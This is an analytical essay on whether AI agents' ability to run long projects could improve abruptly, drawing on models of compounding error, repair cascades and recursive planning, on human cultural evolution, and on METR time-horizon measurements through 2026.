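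Even the start of adequacy may be less sharp than its definition suggests. In early 2026 Cotra thought that agents left in charge of AI research would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks. If later agents lasted months and then years before getting stuck, adequacy would come at the end of a gradual change. Cotra admits that the milestone might already have passed, and that nobody could easily tell, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it.

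Growth by degrees could still be fast. According to Redwood Research, Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later, with a median date of early 2030 for parity. At parity, AI would in effect supply millions of researchers where there are now thousands, and Cotra thought supremacy would follow within another year.

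## Can steady improvement have an abrupt effect?

A threshold in the effect could arise in several ways. Small errors can build up over a long task, repairs can create new flaws, and planning a project can be too long a task for the agents doing it. A simple model of each shows how abrupt the effect could be. Researchers have published the model of errors and compared it with data. The models of repair and planning use invented numbers, so they show only what could happen.

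### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

On a project of 1,000 steps, the agent's success rate rises from almost zero to 90% while its accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested it only on single steps would hardly notice the improvement.

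The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). An agent with accuracy p per step can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the task can be about ten times as long, so no error rate on this scale is a threshold. Even on a single project, the change is less sudden than it looks. To go from 10% to 90% success over 1,000 steps, accuracy per step has to rise from 99.77% to 99.99%, so errors have to become about 22 times rarer. If the error rate halved every seven months, this would take around two and a half years, and longer projects would reach 90% later. If compounding error were the only factor, agents would therefore become able to complete bigger projects one after another, with no point beyond which they could complete all of them.

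Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the accuracy of even the best Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50% within 15 turns.

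The models' earlier errors also made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, even large models went on to make more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps in a single turn, whereas R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. A change in training can thus bring a much larger jump in ability than a slow decline in the error rate would.

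### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding error to METR's tasks. He proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

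The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for agents to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

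People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here S is the chance of completing a task of length t, λ sets how long the tasks can be, and κ sets how the failure rate changes during the task. If κ is 1, the rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a value of about 0.37 for people.

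This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he pointed out that κ had changed little as models improved and that nearly all the progress had come from λ. The next table shows what κ would mean for three agents with the same 50% horizon.

| κ | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|
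| 1 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% |

A lower κ makes the change from success to failure more gradual. But Hamilton warned that the data were limited, and METR's S-shaped curve fitted about as well. The two curves differ most at high levels of reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth of that on METR's, and the data cannot show which is right.

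A deeper problem is that κ may not describe what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 1% risk. An agent would succeed at about 75% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, a 75% success rate at one hour would imply about 5% at ten hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks go on, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the published curves in general are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

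Running the same tasks several times shows whether an agent keeps failing at the same ones. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of falling failure rates. For several of the strongest models, the results pointed to rising rates. But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than they would be as a separate short task.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. The effect was larger in a second model on longer tasks. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the instructions for longer tasks. The assumption therefore doesn't always hold, but it is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to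 fail as they proceed.

The answer affects whether a team of copies gains by handing work from one to the next. If κ were really 0.6 within each task, one agent would complete a task ten times its horizon 6% of the time. Ten agents working in sequence, each doing a tenth of the task, would complete it only 0.1% of the time, because each new agent would start with a high risk of failure. If the risk rises during a task, handing over to a fresh copy helps. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its errors fell to roughly the level of the short task. A team could do the same only if someone checked the intermediate result.

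### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was behind an earlier dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance only at 540 billion parameters. If these abilities could appear without warning, the ability to run a large project might too.

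Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a whole five-digit answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers therefore makes steady improvement look like a leap. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, the leap disappeared. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

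Wei and colleagues had already noted that such scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which do not require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps on those questions also disappeared under a smoother score based on the probability a model assigns to each option.

The finding that the skill improves steadily doesn't rule out an abrupt effect. A shop needs every digit of a customer's total to be right, so an all-or-nothing score is the correct measure for the shop, and the jump in that score reflects a real change in the system's usefulness.

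*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues later concluded that some abilities appear only once a model's general prediction error falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains when the abilities are measured with continuous scores.

Chance also affects where a jump appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting settings. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes, with few in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. Some minimum size was necessary for success, but most models needed to be considerably larger, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A developer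 who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump where the chance of success has changed only a little.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined small language models at different stages of training. On a task such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, but the timing varied between training runs.

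Both studies tested narrow skills in small models, whereas running a project requires many skills. If a model acquires hundreds of skills in separate jumps at different times, its overall ability will still rise smoothly. Its overall ability would jump only if it gained one skill whose absence had been holding back all the others.

The choice of training tasks may also affect whether progress is steady or abrupt. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether its final answer was right. They trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. When the lengths rose in small steps, success on each one made the next learnable, and progress was steady. When the gaps between lengths were large, the models made no visible progress on the harder problems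 for long periods, then improved abruptly or stayed stuck. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports similar plateaus and surges in models of 4 and 14 billion parameters on programming tasks. But it measured how often the models passed every test, so some of the abruptness could come from the scoring.

If the same holds for agents, a developer that trains them on projects lasting a day, a week, a month and a year should see steadier progress than one that uses only day-long and year-long projects.

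### When repairs create new flaws

The model of compounding error assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, but real agents test their work and repair it. Suppose a project starts with F flaws and each fix introduces R new ones on average. Fixing the original flaws creates F·R new ones, fixing those creates F·R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total number of fixes is:

F + F·R + F·R² + … = F / (1 − R)

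The total is 2F at R = 0.5 and 10F at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, it has no limit. The same sum describes an epidemic, where R is the number of people each patient infects.

For example, suppose an online shop's software has 200 flaws. At R = 0.9, about 70 flaws remain after ten rounds of repairs, and the agents finish after 2,000 fixes in all. At R = 1.1, the number of flaws has grown to about 520 after ten rounds, even though it would be hard to tell the two sets of agents apart by looking at any one fix.

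How much a drop in R matters depends on where R starts. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the work from 400 fixes to 333. An equal drop from 1.05 to 0.95 turns an endless project into one that takes 4,000 fixes. The change is still not completely abrupt, because a project with R just below 1 takes so long that a company may give up on it. If the company will pay for 2,000 fixes, R has to be 0.9 or lower. If agents become ten times cheaper, the same budget covers 20,000 fixes and an R of 0.99 is low enough, but no budget is large enough when R is 1.

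*Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) found that each fix to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had led to about 0.05 follow-up fixes within 180 days and another 0.04 within five years. This puts R at about 0.09, far below 1. In the third quarter of 2026, follow-ups to older code came about three times as fast. If that rate continued and the supply of undiscovered flaws did not run down, R would rise to 0.17. R would come close to 1 only if follow-ups to older code kept coming at 20 to 25 times their earlier rate. However, experienced maintainers look after the kernel, and agents working alone on a new project could have a much higher R.

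R may also change during a project. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 AI models on long-term software maintenance and counted how often a change broke something that had worked before. For 12 of the models, these breaks became more frequent in later rounds, although each tended to do less damage. The paper suggests this happens because the models finish the easy requirements early and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. A project could then begin with R safely below 1 and get stuck near the end.

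Earlier changes can also make code harder to work with, which the model leaves out. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from tests that already fail when the next task begins. Code that is harder to work with may contain no flaw to fix, yet it could raise R for every later repair.

The threshold at R = 1 also depends on the assumption that repairs can create flaws without limit. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) distinguishes the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects from the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose each revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If these rates stay constant, the share of right answers settles at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If each revision spoils only 3%, it settles at 91%. Here steady improvement brings steadily better results,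 with no threshold, because a fixed set of answers can contain only so many errors. In software, however, a repair can add new code, which can have its own flaws.

### When planning is itself a long job

Repairs will not save a project if no agent can plan it. Let D(L) be the number of hours it takes to plan a project of L hours, and suppose that

D(L) = 10.54 × √L

With a factor of 10.54, a 1,000-hour project takes 333 hours to plan, as in Cotra's six-month example. An agent that can do jobs of up to 150 hours can't write this plan alone, but planning is also a job, so agents can try to divide it. By the same formula, working out how to divide the 333-hour job takes 192 hours, which is still too long. Working out how to divide the 192-hour job takes 146 hours, which one agent can manage. Other agents can then do the 192-hour job in pieces to find out how to divide the 333-hour job. Once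 the team has done that job in pieces too, it has the plan for the project.

Another level of planning would take 127 hours, and the one after that 119. Further levels would get closer to 111 hours but never go below it, because a 111-hour job takes as long to plan as to do.

| Longest job an agent can do | Levels of planning for a 1,000-hour project | Levels for a 100,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
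| 150 hours | 3 | 5 |
| 120 hours | 5 | 7 |
| 100 hours | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |

This is the kind of on/off point Cotra describes. Agents that can do 100-hour jobs can't complete anything longer, while agents that can do 120-hour jobs can complete a project of any size. A project 100 times as large needs only two more levels. However, with five levels, planning the 1,000-hour project adds about 920 hours of work.

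The threshold depends heavily on how quickly agents plan. If better records halved the planning time at every length, the threshold would fall from 111 hours to 28, even if the agents got no better at long jobs. That would be close to the 50% horizon of the best public models, but this scheme needs every plan to work.

If planning always takes a third as long as the project, so that D(L) = L/3, the planning jobs for a 1,000-hour project take 333, 111, 37, 12 and 4 hours. Agents that can do 100-hour jobs need three levels, and agents that can do only ten-hour jobs need five. There is no longer a threshold, though better agents need fewer levels and so have less to coordinate.

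Both formulas give 333 hours for a 1,000-hour project, so Cotra's example can't show which is more accurate. They differ most for short jobs. A ten-hour job takes 33 hours to plan under the square-root formula and about three under the other. The square-root formula fits Cotra's observation that splitting up a one-hour bug fix takes longer than doing it, though it may sound absurd. The important question is whether jobs of a week or two also take longer to split up than to do. Researchers could find out by timing people as they divide up jobs of 50, 200 and 1,000 hours for colleagues who don't know the project.

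Both versions assume that every plan is correct and that the finished pieces fit together. Suppose instead that each level's plan has a 90% chance of being sound, and that nobody notices when it isn't. Under the square-root formula, agents that can do 112-hour jobs need nine levels for the 1,000-hour project, so the chance that all their plans are sound is 39%. That chance rises to 73% for agents that can do 150-hour jobs and 90% for those that can write the whole plan alone. Success would still jump at 111 hours, but much of the improvement would come gradually after that.

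## Does human history show such a threshold?

People who expect a threshold often point to the rise of humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split a few million years ago. The two species still have similar brains, but humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. If a fairly small change in individuals had such a large effect, the argument goes, a slightly better AI model might make a similar difference to a team of its copies. People who expect growth by degrees reply that the difference came from shared knowledge, which took many thousands of years to build up.

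### A small change in the brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, relies heavily on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' and look like scaled-up versions of them, with a larger prefrontal cortex. But Yudkowsky doubts that size mattered most. Natural selection can enlarge organs quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in how the brain processes information, and that evolution produced this difference in a few hundred thousand generations.

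The improvements don't seem to have become much harder as human ancestors evolved. If they had, Yudkowsky argues, chimpanzees would have had time to catch up while human ancestors struggled with the next step, and might now have a simple language. He infers that better algorithms could bring AI large gains too. But this argument supports large returns on each improvement, which gradual progress could also produce.

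The argument for a threshold is that humans crossed one when they became able to accumulate knowledge. This could count against a jump in AI, because AI models learn from human writing and so start past that threshold. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only "1% over the threshold". People can't copy skills directly to one another, and every child needs years of schooling, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI at will.

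Yudkowsky accepts that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit, but points out that the gains after the printing press seem much larger than those from speech or writing. If so, human history contains several large steps, some of which came long after people began to accumulate knowledge.

### Jumps to universality

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), uses the phrase "jump to universality" for a small change that lets a system represent or do everything in its domain. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator for printing tables, whose operator had to set the cogs by hand. Babbage realised that punched cards could set them instead, and that letting the machine also punch new cards and choose which card to read next would be enough to make it a general-purpose computer, able to carry out any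 computation.

Deutsch thinks that people are universal in a similar way, and can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Some writers on AI see the same kind of threshold in planning. They think a mind either can plan with a completely new idea or it can't. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses, for example, can work out before playing a game that the centre square is a good place to start. On this view, an agent with this ability could plan an unfamiliar project from a description, while a slightly weaker one could plan only the kinds of project it had practised.

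One objection is that universality of this sort is easy to achieve. Computers have had it for decades, and programmers long ago gave them planning methods that can in principle work on any problem. These methods achieved little until the machines also had good knowledge to work with.

Universality also doesn't imply speed. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but can follow instructions on an endless paper tape, and so simulates the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The person would produce von Neumann's results but still wouldn't understand linear algebra. A company that needs its shop software this year can't use an agent that would take a million years to finish it.

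Deutsch's account better explains why copying matters. He argues that jumps to universality happen only in digital systems, because only these allow error correction. Speech uses a small set of distinct sounds, so a listener can repeat a sentence exactly even after hearing it in a strong accent. If every slight change of sound altered the meaning, a story would drift further from the original with each retelling.

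### When knowledge starts to build up

Many researchers think humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another. Young children do about as well as chimpanzees on tests of memory and simple physics, but are far better at imitation. Ngo similarly thinks it took millions of people pooling their knowledge to take over the world from the chimpanzees, since no single human was clever enough to do it alone.

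Human culture accumulated slowly at first. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) traces this from stone flakes about 3.4 million years ago to hand axes by 1.8 million years ago. Elaborate kits of blades, needles and drills appeared only 35,000 to 45,000 years ago, and farming came later.

Lewis and Laland also built a model of how such a build-up could start. A group begins with two simple skills or tools. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents something from scratch, combines two things it already has, modifies one, or loses one. More faithful copying makes losses rarer. In the model, small improvements in copying were enough to start a lasting build-up. Progress depended more on combining what the group already had than on inventing things from scratch, which hardly mattered.

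In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo explains why small improvements in copying can matter so much. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten handovers on average. At 95% it survives for about twenty, so people have twice as long to improve it.

A simpler model than Lewis and Laland's makes the threshold easy to see. Suppose each generation invents one technique from scratch, and the next generation learns each existing technique with probability c. Suppose also that every ten techniques it learns lead to one new one. Each technique then leaves 1.1c techniques in the next generation. If 1.1c is below 1, the total settles at

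N = 1 / (1 − 1.1c)

If 1.1c is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. This is the same sum as for repairs that create new flaws, except that here people want 1.1c to be above 1. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

| Chance of learning each technique | Number of techniques in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 91% | No limit, doubling about every 17,000 years |
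| 95% | No limit, doubling about every 400 years |

This is a threshold in the effect, since nothing special happens to people's ability to copy between 90% and 91%. It exists because new techniques build on old ones. If they didn't, the formula would be 1 / (1 − c), and the total would stay finite for anything short of perfect copying. The table also weakens the objection that the human rise took too long to involve a threshold, because a group just past the threshold would see almost no change for thousands of years.

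Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, found a similar threshold in a more detailed simulation in which brains could also evolve. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals who could learn alone or from others. Larger brains were a disadvantage in themselves but held more knowledge, which helped their owners survive. When everyone started out learning from others, large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When everyone started out learning alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be nearly perfect, because at first there was little worth copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that their set-up may exaggerate these results.

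They also suggest that once brains could grow no larger, people kept advancing by dividing knowledge and labour among themselves. In their account, division of labour extends a build-up already under way. The argument that agents could finish any project by dividing it into 80-hour pieces, however, depends on division of labour from the start.

Real copying is less uniform than these models assume. *Culture without copying or selection* points out that people pass some things on more faithfully than others. As a reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* put it, catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill could then have its own threshold, and a group whose teaching improved would cross them one after another, so its total knowledge would rise by degrees. Ngo granted the point but replied that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites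 for others, as cutting a straight beam is for building a house.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Even if humans crossed a threshold, AI may not. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture. Passing on knowledge can help a whole group enormously, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from it. There may therefore have been a few simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at culture but would not have spread through the population. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful work all along. They are likely to adopt such changes as soon as the changes help, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

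A reader defended this argument with the example of a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research problem. The student learns it very quickly because of years of practice with mathematics. A chart of the student's skill in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on something else. Someone who had studied algebra from the beginning would have made steadier progress.

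Ngo doubts that developers will be much better than evolution at noticing what is useful. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book, *Perceptrons*, set out their limits. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope other skills follow. Ngo put the chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI at only 30%, and called the estimate very rough. The reader answered that how well developers search matters less than what they search for. Even clumsy developers would make continuous progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

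Developers may not have been selecting for teamwork among agents. METR's tasks involve no other agents, so a developer that trained and tested models only on such tasks would be selecting for solo work. If it then started to reward teamwork, that skill could improve very fast, because the models would already be good at most of what teamwork requires. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, since he expects smooth progress in whatever developers select for and notes that other features of a technology often change rapidly. How far his expectation of smooth progress applies to dividing work therefore depends on how long developers have been training models to do it.

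### One case with several causes

Human brains, groups, languages and childhoods all changed over the same few million years, so it is hard to tell from the record which change mattered most. Yudkowsky admits that supposed one-time gains are "hard to falsify or confirm by staring at raw growth records". The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be studying the question on a planet where no species had built up technology. The fact that it happened here is therefore weak evidence of how easy it was.

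Humans and chimpanzees are only one case, but they show that creatures with similar brains can differ enormously in what they achieve as groups. This supports the possibility of a threshold in what groups of AI agents can achieve, but it doesn't show how good the agents would have to be to reach one, or whether they already have.

The case for a threshold in the ability itself is weaker, because other animals seem to have traces of it. New Caledonian crows in some regions make stepped tools that may be improvements on simpler ones, though Lewis and Laland note that a single crow might have invented them. Pigeons are a better example, because their routes improve over successive generations. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this with simple simulated navigators without sophisticated communication. The rarity of human-like culture does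 not require a rare leap in intellect either. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that accurate copying evolves only under fairly strict conditions, for example where learning alone has serious drawbacks.

### Are copies better placed than people?

AI models don't have to build up human knowledge from scratch, because developers train them on what people have written. But a team of copies must still accumulate knowledge about its own project. Each new copy learns from the team's notes much as a new generation learns from its culture. If the next copy can use too little of what the last one learned, the team will keep rediscovering the same facts, however many copies it has.

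The team could find out much sooner than people did whether it was past the threshold. At 91% in the table, the total doubles about every 700 generations. That takes people 17,000 years, but it would take the team a month if a new copy took over every hour.

Copies can also exchange long documents in seconds and without errors. But the c in the model is the chance that the next generation can use a technique, and an error-free file doesn't guarantee that. One copy may leave a note never to change the tax table but omit the reason, and the next copy won't know what to do when the tax law changes. A human engineer who stayed on the project would remember the reason, but the copy that wrote the note loses that memory when it stops running. A developer can train a later model on records of the work, but this doesn't help the copies already running.

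Sharing everything may even do harm. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory experiments in which people pass on and improve things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to build up when people could teach or talk to one another, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. Partial connection probably helps because separate subgroups try different approaches and combine them later, whereas people who see everything tend to settle on the same idea. A thousand copies of an AI model that read the same notes are a fully connected group. A company could keep some of them apart for a while, but they might still have the same blind spots because they share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If one copy wrongly records that a supplier's prices include tax, the others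 can build on the mistake within minutes, and perhaps none of them will detect it.

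## Do measurements over time show a jump?

Human history is a single case, but developers release several AI models a year, and METR has measured the time horizons of models going back to 2019. These measurements show fast growth that became faster around 2024, with no clear jump from one model to the next. But the record is weakest for the longest tasks, where a jump would matter most.

### What each kind of change would look like

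Researchers usually plot time horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line, and other kinds of growth have different shapes:

- In a *step*, the horizon leaps with one model and then grows at its old rate. The line breaks and continues higher up, parallel to where it was before.
- In a *steeper exponential*, the line has a kink. It is straight before and after, but each doubling takes less time after the kink.
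- In *superexponential growth*, the line keeps bending upwards, and it may become vertical on a definite date.

A threshold in the ability to do long tasks would probably appear as a step in the measurements. If AI will eventually have no limit on task length, as some argue, growth should be superexponential. A steeper exponential supports neither idea, because it is still gradual growth, only faster.

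A short period of faster growth can look like a step on a chart covering decades, even if no single model was a large improvement on the one before. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, describes a scenario in which horizons double every 3.5 months for two years before returning to the older rate of once every seven months. Horizons would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend.

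Superexponential growth is hard to recognise early. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months. The table compares this with steady doubling, starting from a horizon of 27 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | If every doubling takes 3.6 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
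|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 hours | 11 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 864 hours | 18 months | 15 months |
| 10 | about 14 working years | 36 months | 23 months |
| 20 | about 14,000 working years | 72 months | 32 months |
| No limit | infinite | never | 36 months |

After five doublings the two forecasts are only about three months apart. An error of a factor of two in a measured horizon equals one doubling, or 3.6 months, which is enough to hide the difference. By the time the bend was obvious, AI systems would already be doing tasks that take people years.

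### The record so far

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR explains that an exponential fitted these data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as the superexponential forecast above does. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth showed no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would move the ceiling enormously.

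METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR then retested 14 models. The next table gives the doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old scores for the oldest models |
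| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both sets of tasks, so growth almost certainly sped up. The table alone doesn't show whether it sped up once or has kept speeding up.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Their figure of 27 hours for the best public models comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

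### One kink or a continuing bend?

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days in the January figures for models since 2024. If doubling times had been getting steadily shorter, it should have been less than 89 days. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the data fit a single increase in the growth rate around 2024 better than a continuing acceleration.

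The best-known superexponential forecast, AI 2027, was too fast. A reader in a LessWrong forum discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), pointed out that its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and at the end of the year even the best 50% horizon was only about five hours. This counts against that curve, but a more gradual superexponential curve would still fit.

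A jump could also have come in 2025, when developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and had begun training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that this might bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than in earlier years, without any very large jumps.

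Forecasts based on a smooth trend have done better. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, which Cotra raised in case the recent speed-up was real. By March, Cotra thought the prediction was far too cautious. It now looks quite good, though the 27 hours were measured using tasks that METR introduced after the prediction.

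General AI ability and time horizons have both grown faster since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast early that year. If AI had suddenly gained the skills needed for long projects, horizons would probably have outpaced general ability. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much computing power that developers could no longer multiply it cheaply. The November doubling time shows no slowdown yet.

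Some readers of the essay saw a different pattern in horizons at 80% success, which seemed to rise quickly until o3, in early 2025, and then return to roughly their old rate of growth. One suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, while METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. The difference matters because Cotra's on/off point requires agents to complete 80-hour tasks consistently. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now about 5.4 hours and must double 3.9 times to reach 80 hours. That would take 14 months at the recent rate or 27 months at the old one.

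### Was Claude Mythos a step?

The best candidate for a jump is Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that appeared in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR also plotted unreleased models on a general capability index. These kept improving faster than the old trend, which Mowshowitz argues rules out a jump with no change in rate. METR estimates that the rate doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

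A jump followed by faster growth is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redrew METR's chart without its trend lines and then tried others. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the points well. The chart has too few points to settle this, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

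Even if the general index jumped when Mythos was released, the jump may be no bigger than the extra computation would predict. The chart shows Mythos taking over from Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models. A jump in a general index also would not show that planning or teamwork had improved as suddenly.

### How few long tasks there are

Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. To measure a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and it was running out of them for the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

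By the time Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, the estimates had become very uncertain. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Someone who calculated a doubling time from this 12 hours and November's 27 hours would get about eight months, and might conclude that progress had slowed sharply. Starting from 5.3 hours would give about four months, and starting from 66 would give no growth. With this much uncertainty, the data can't reveal a slight change in the growth rate and could hide a fairly large jump.

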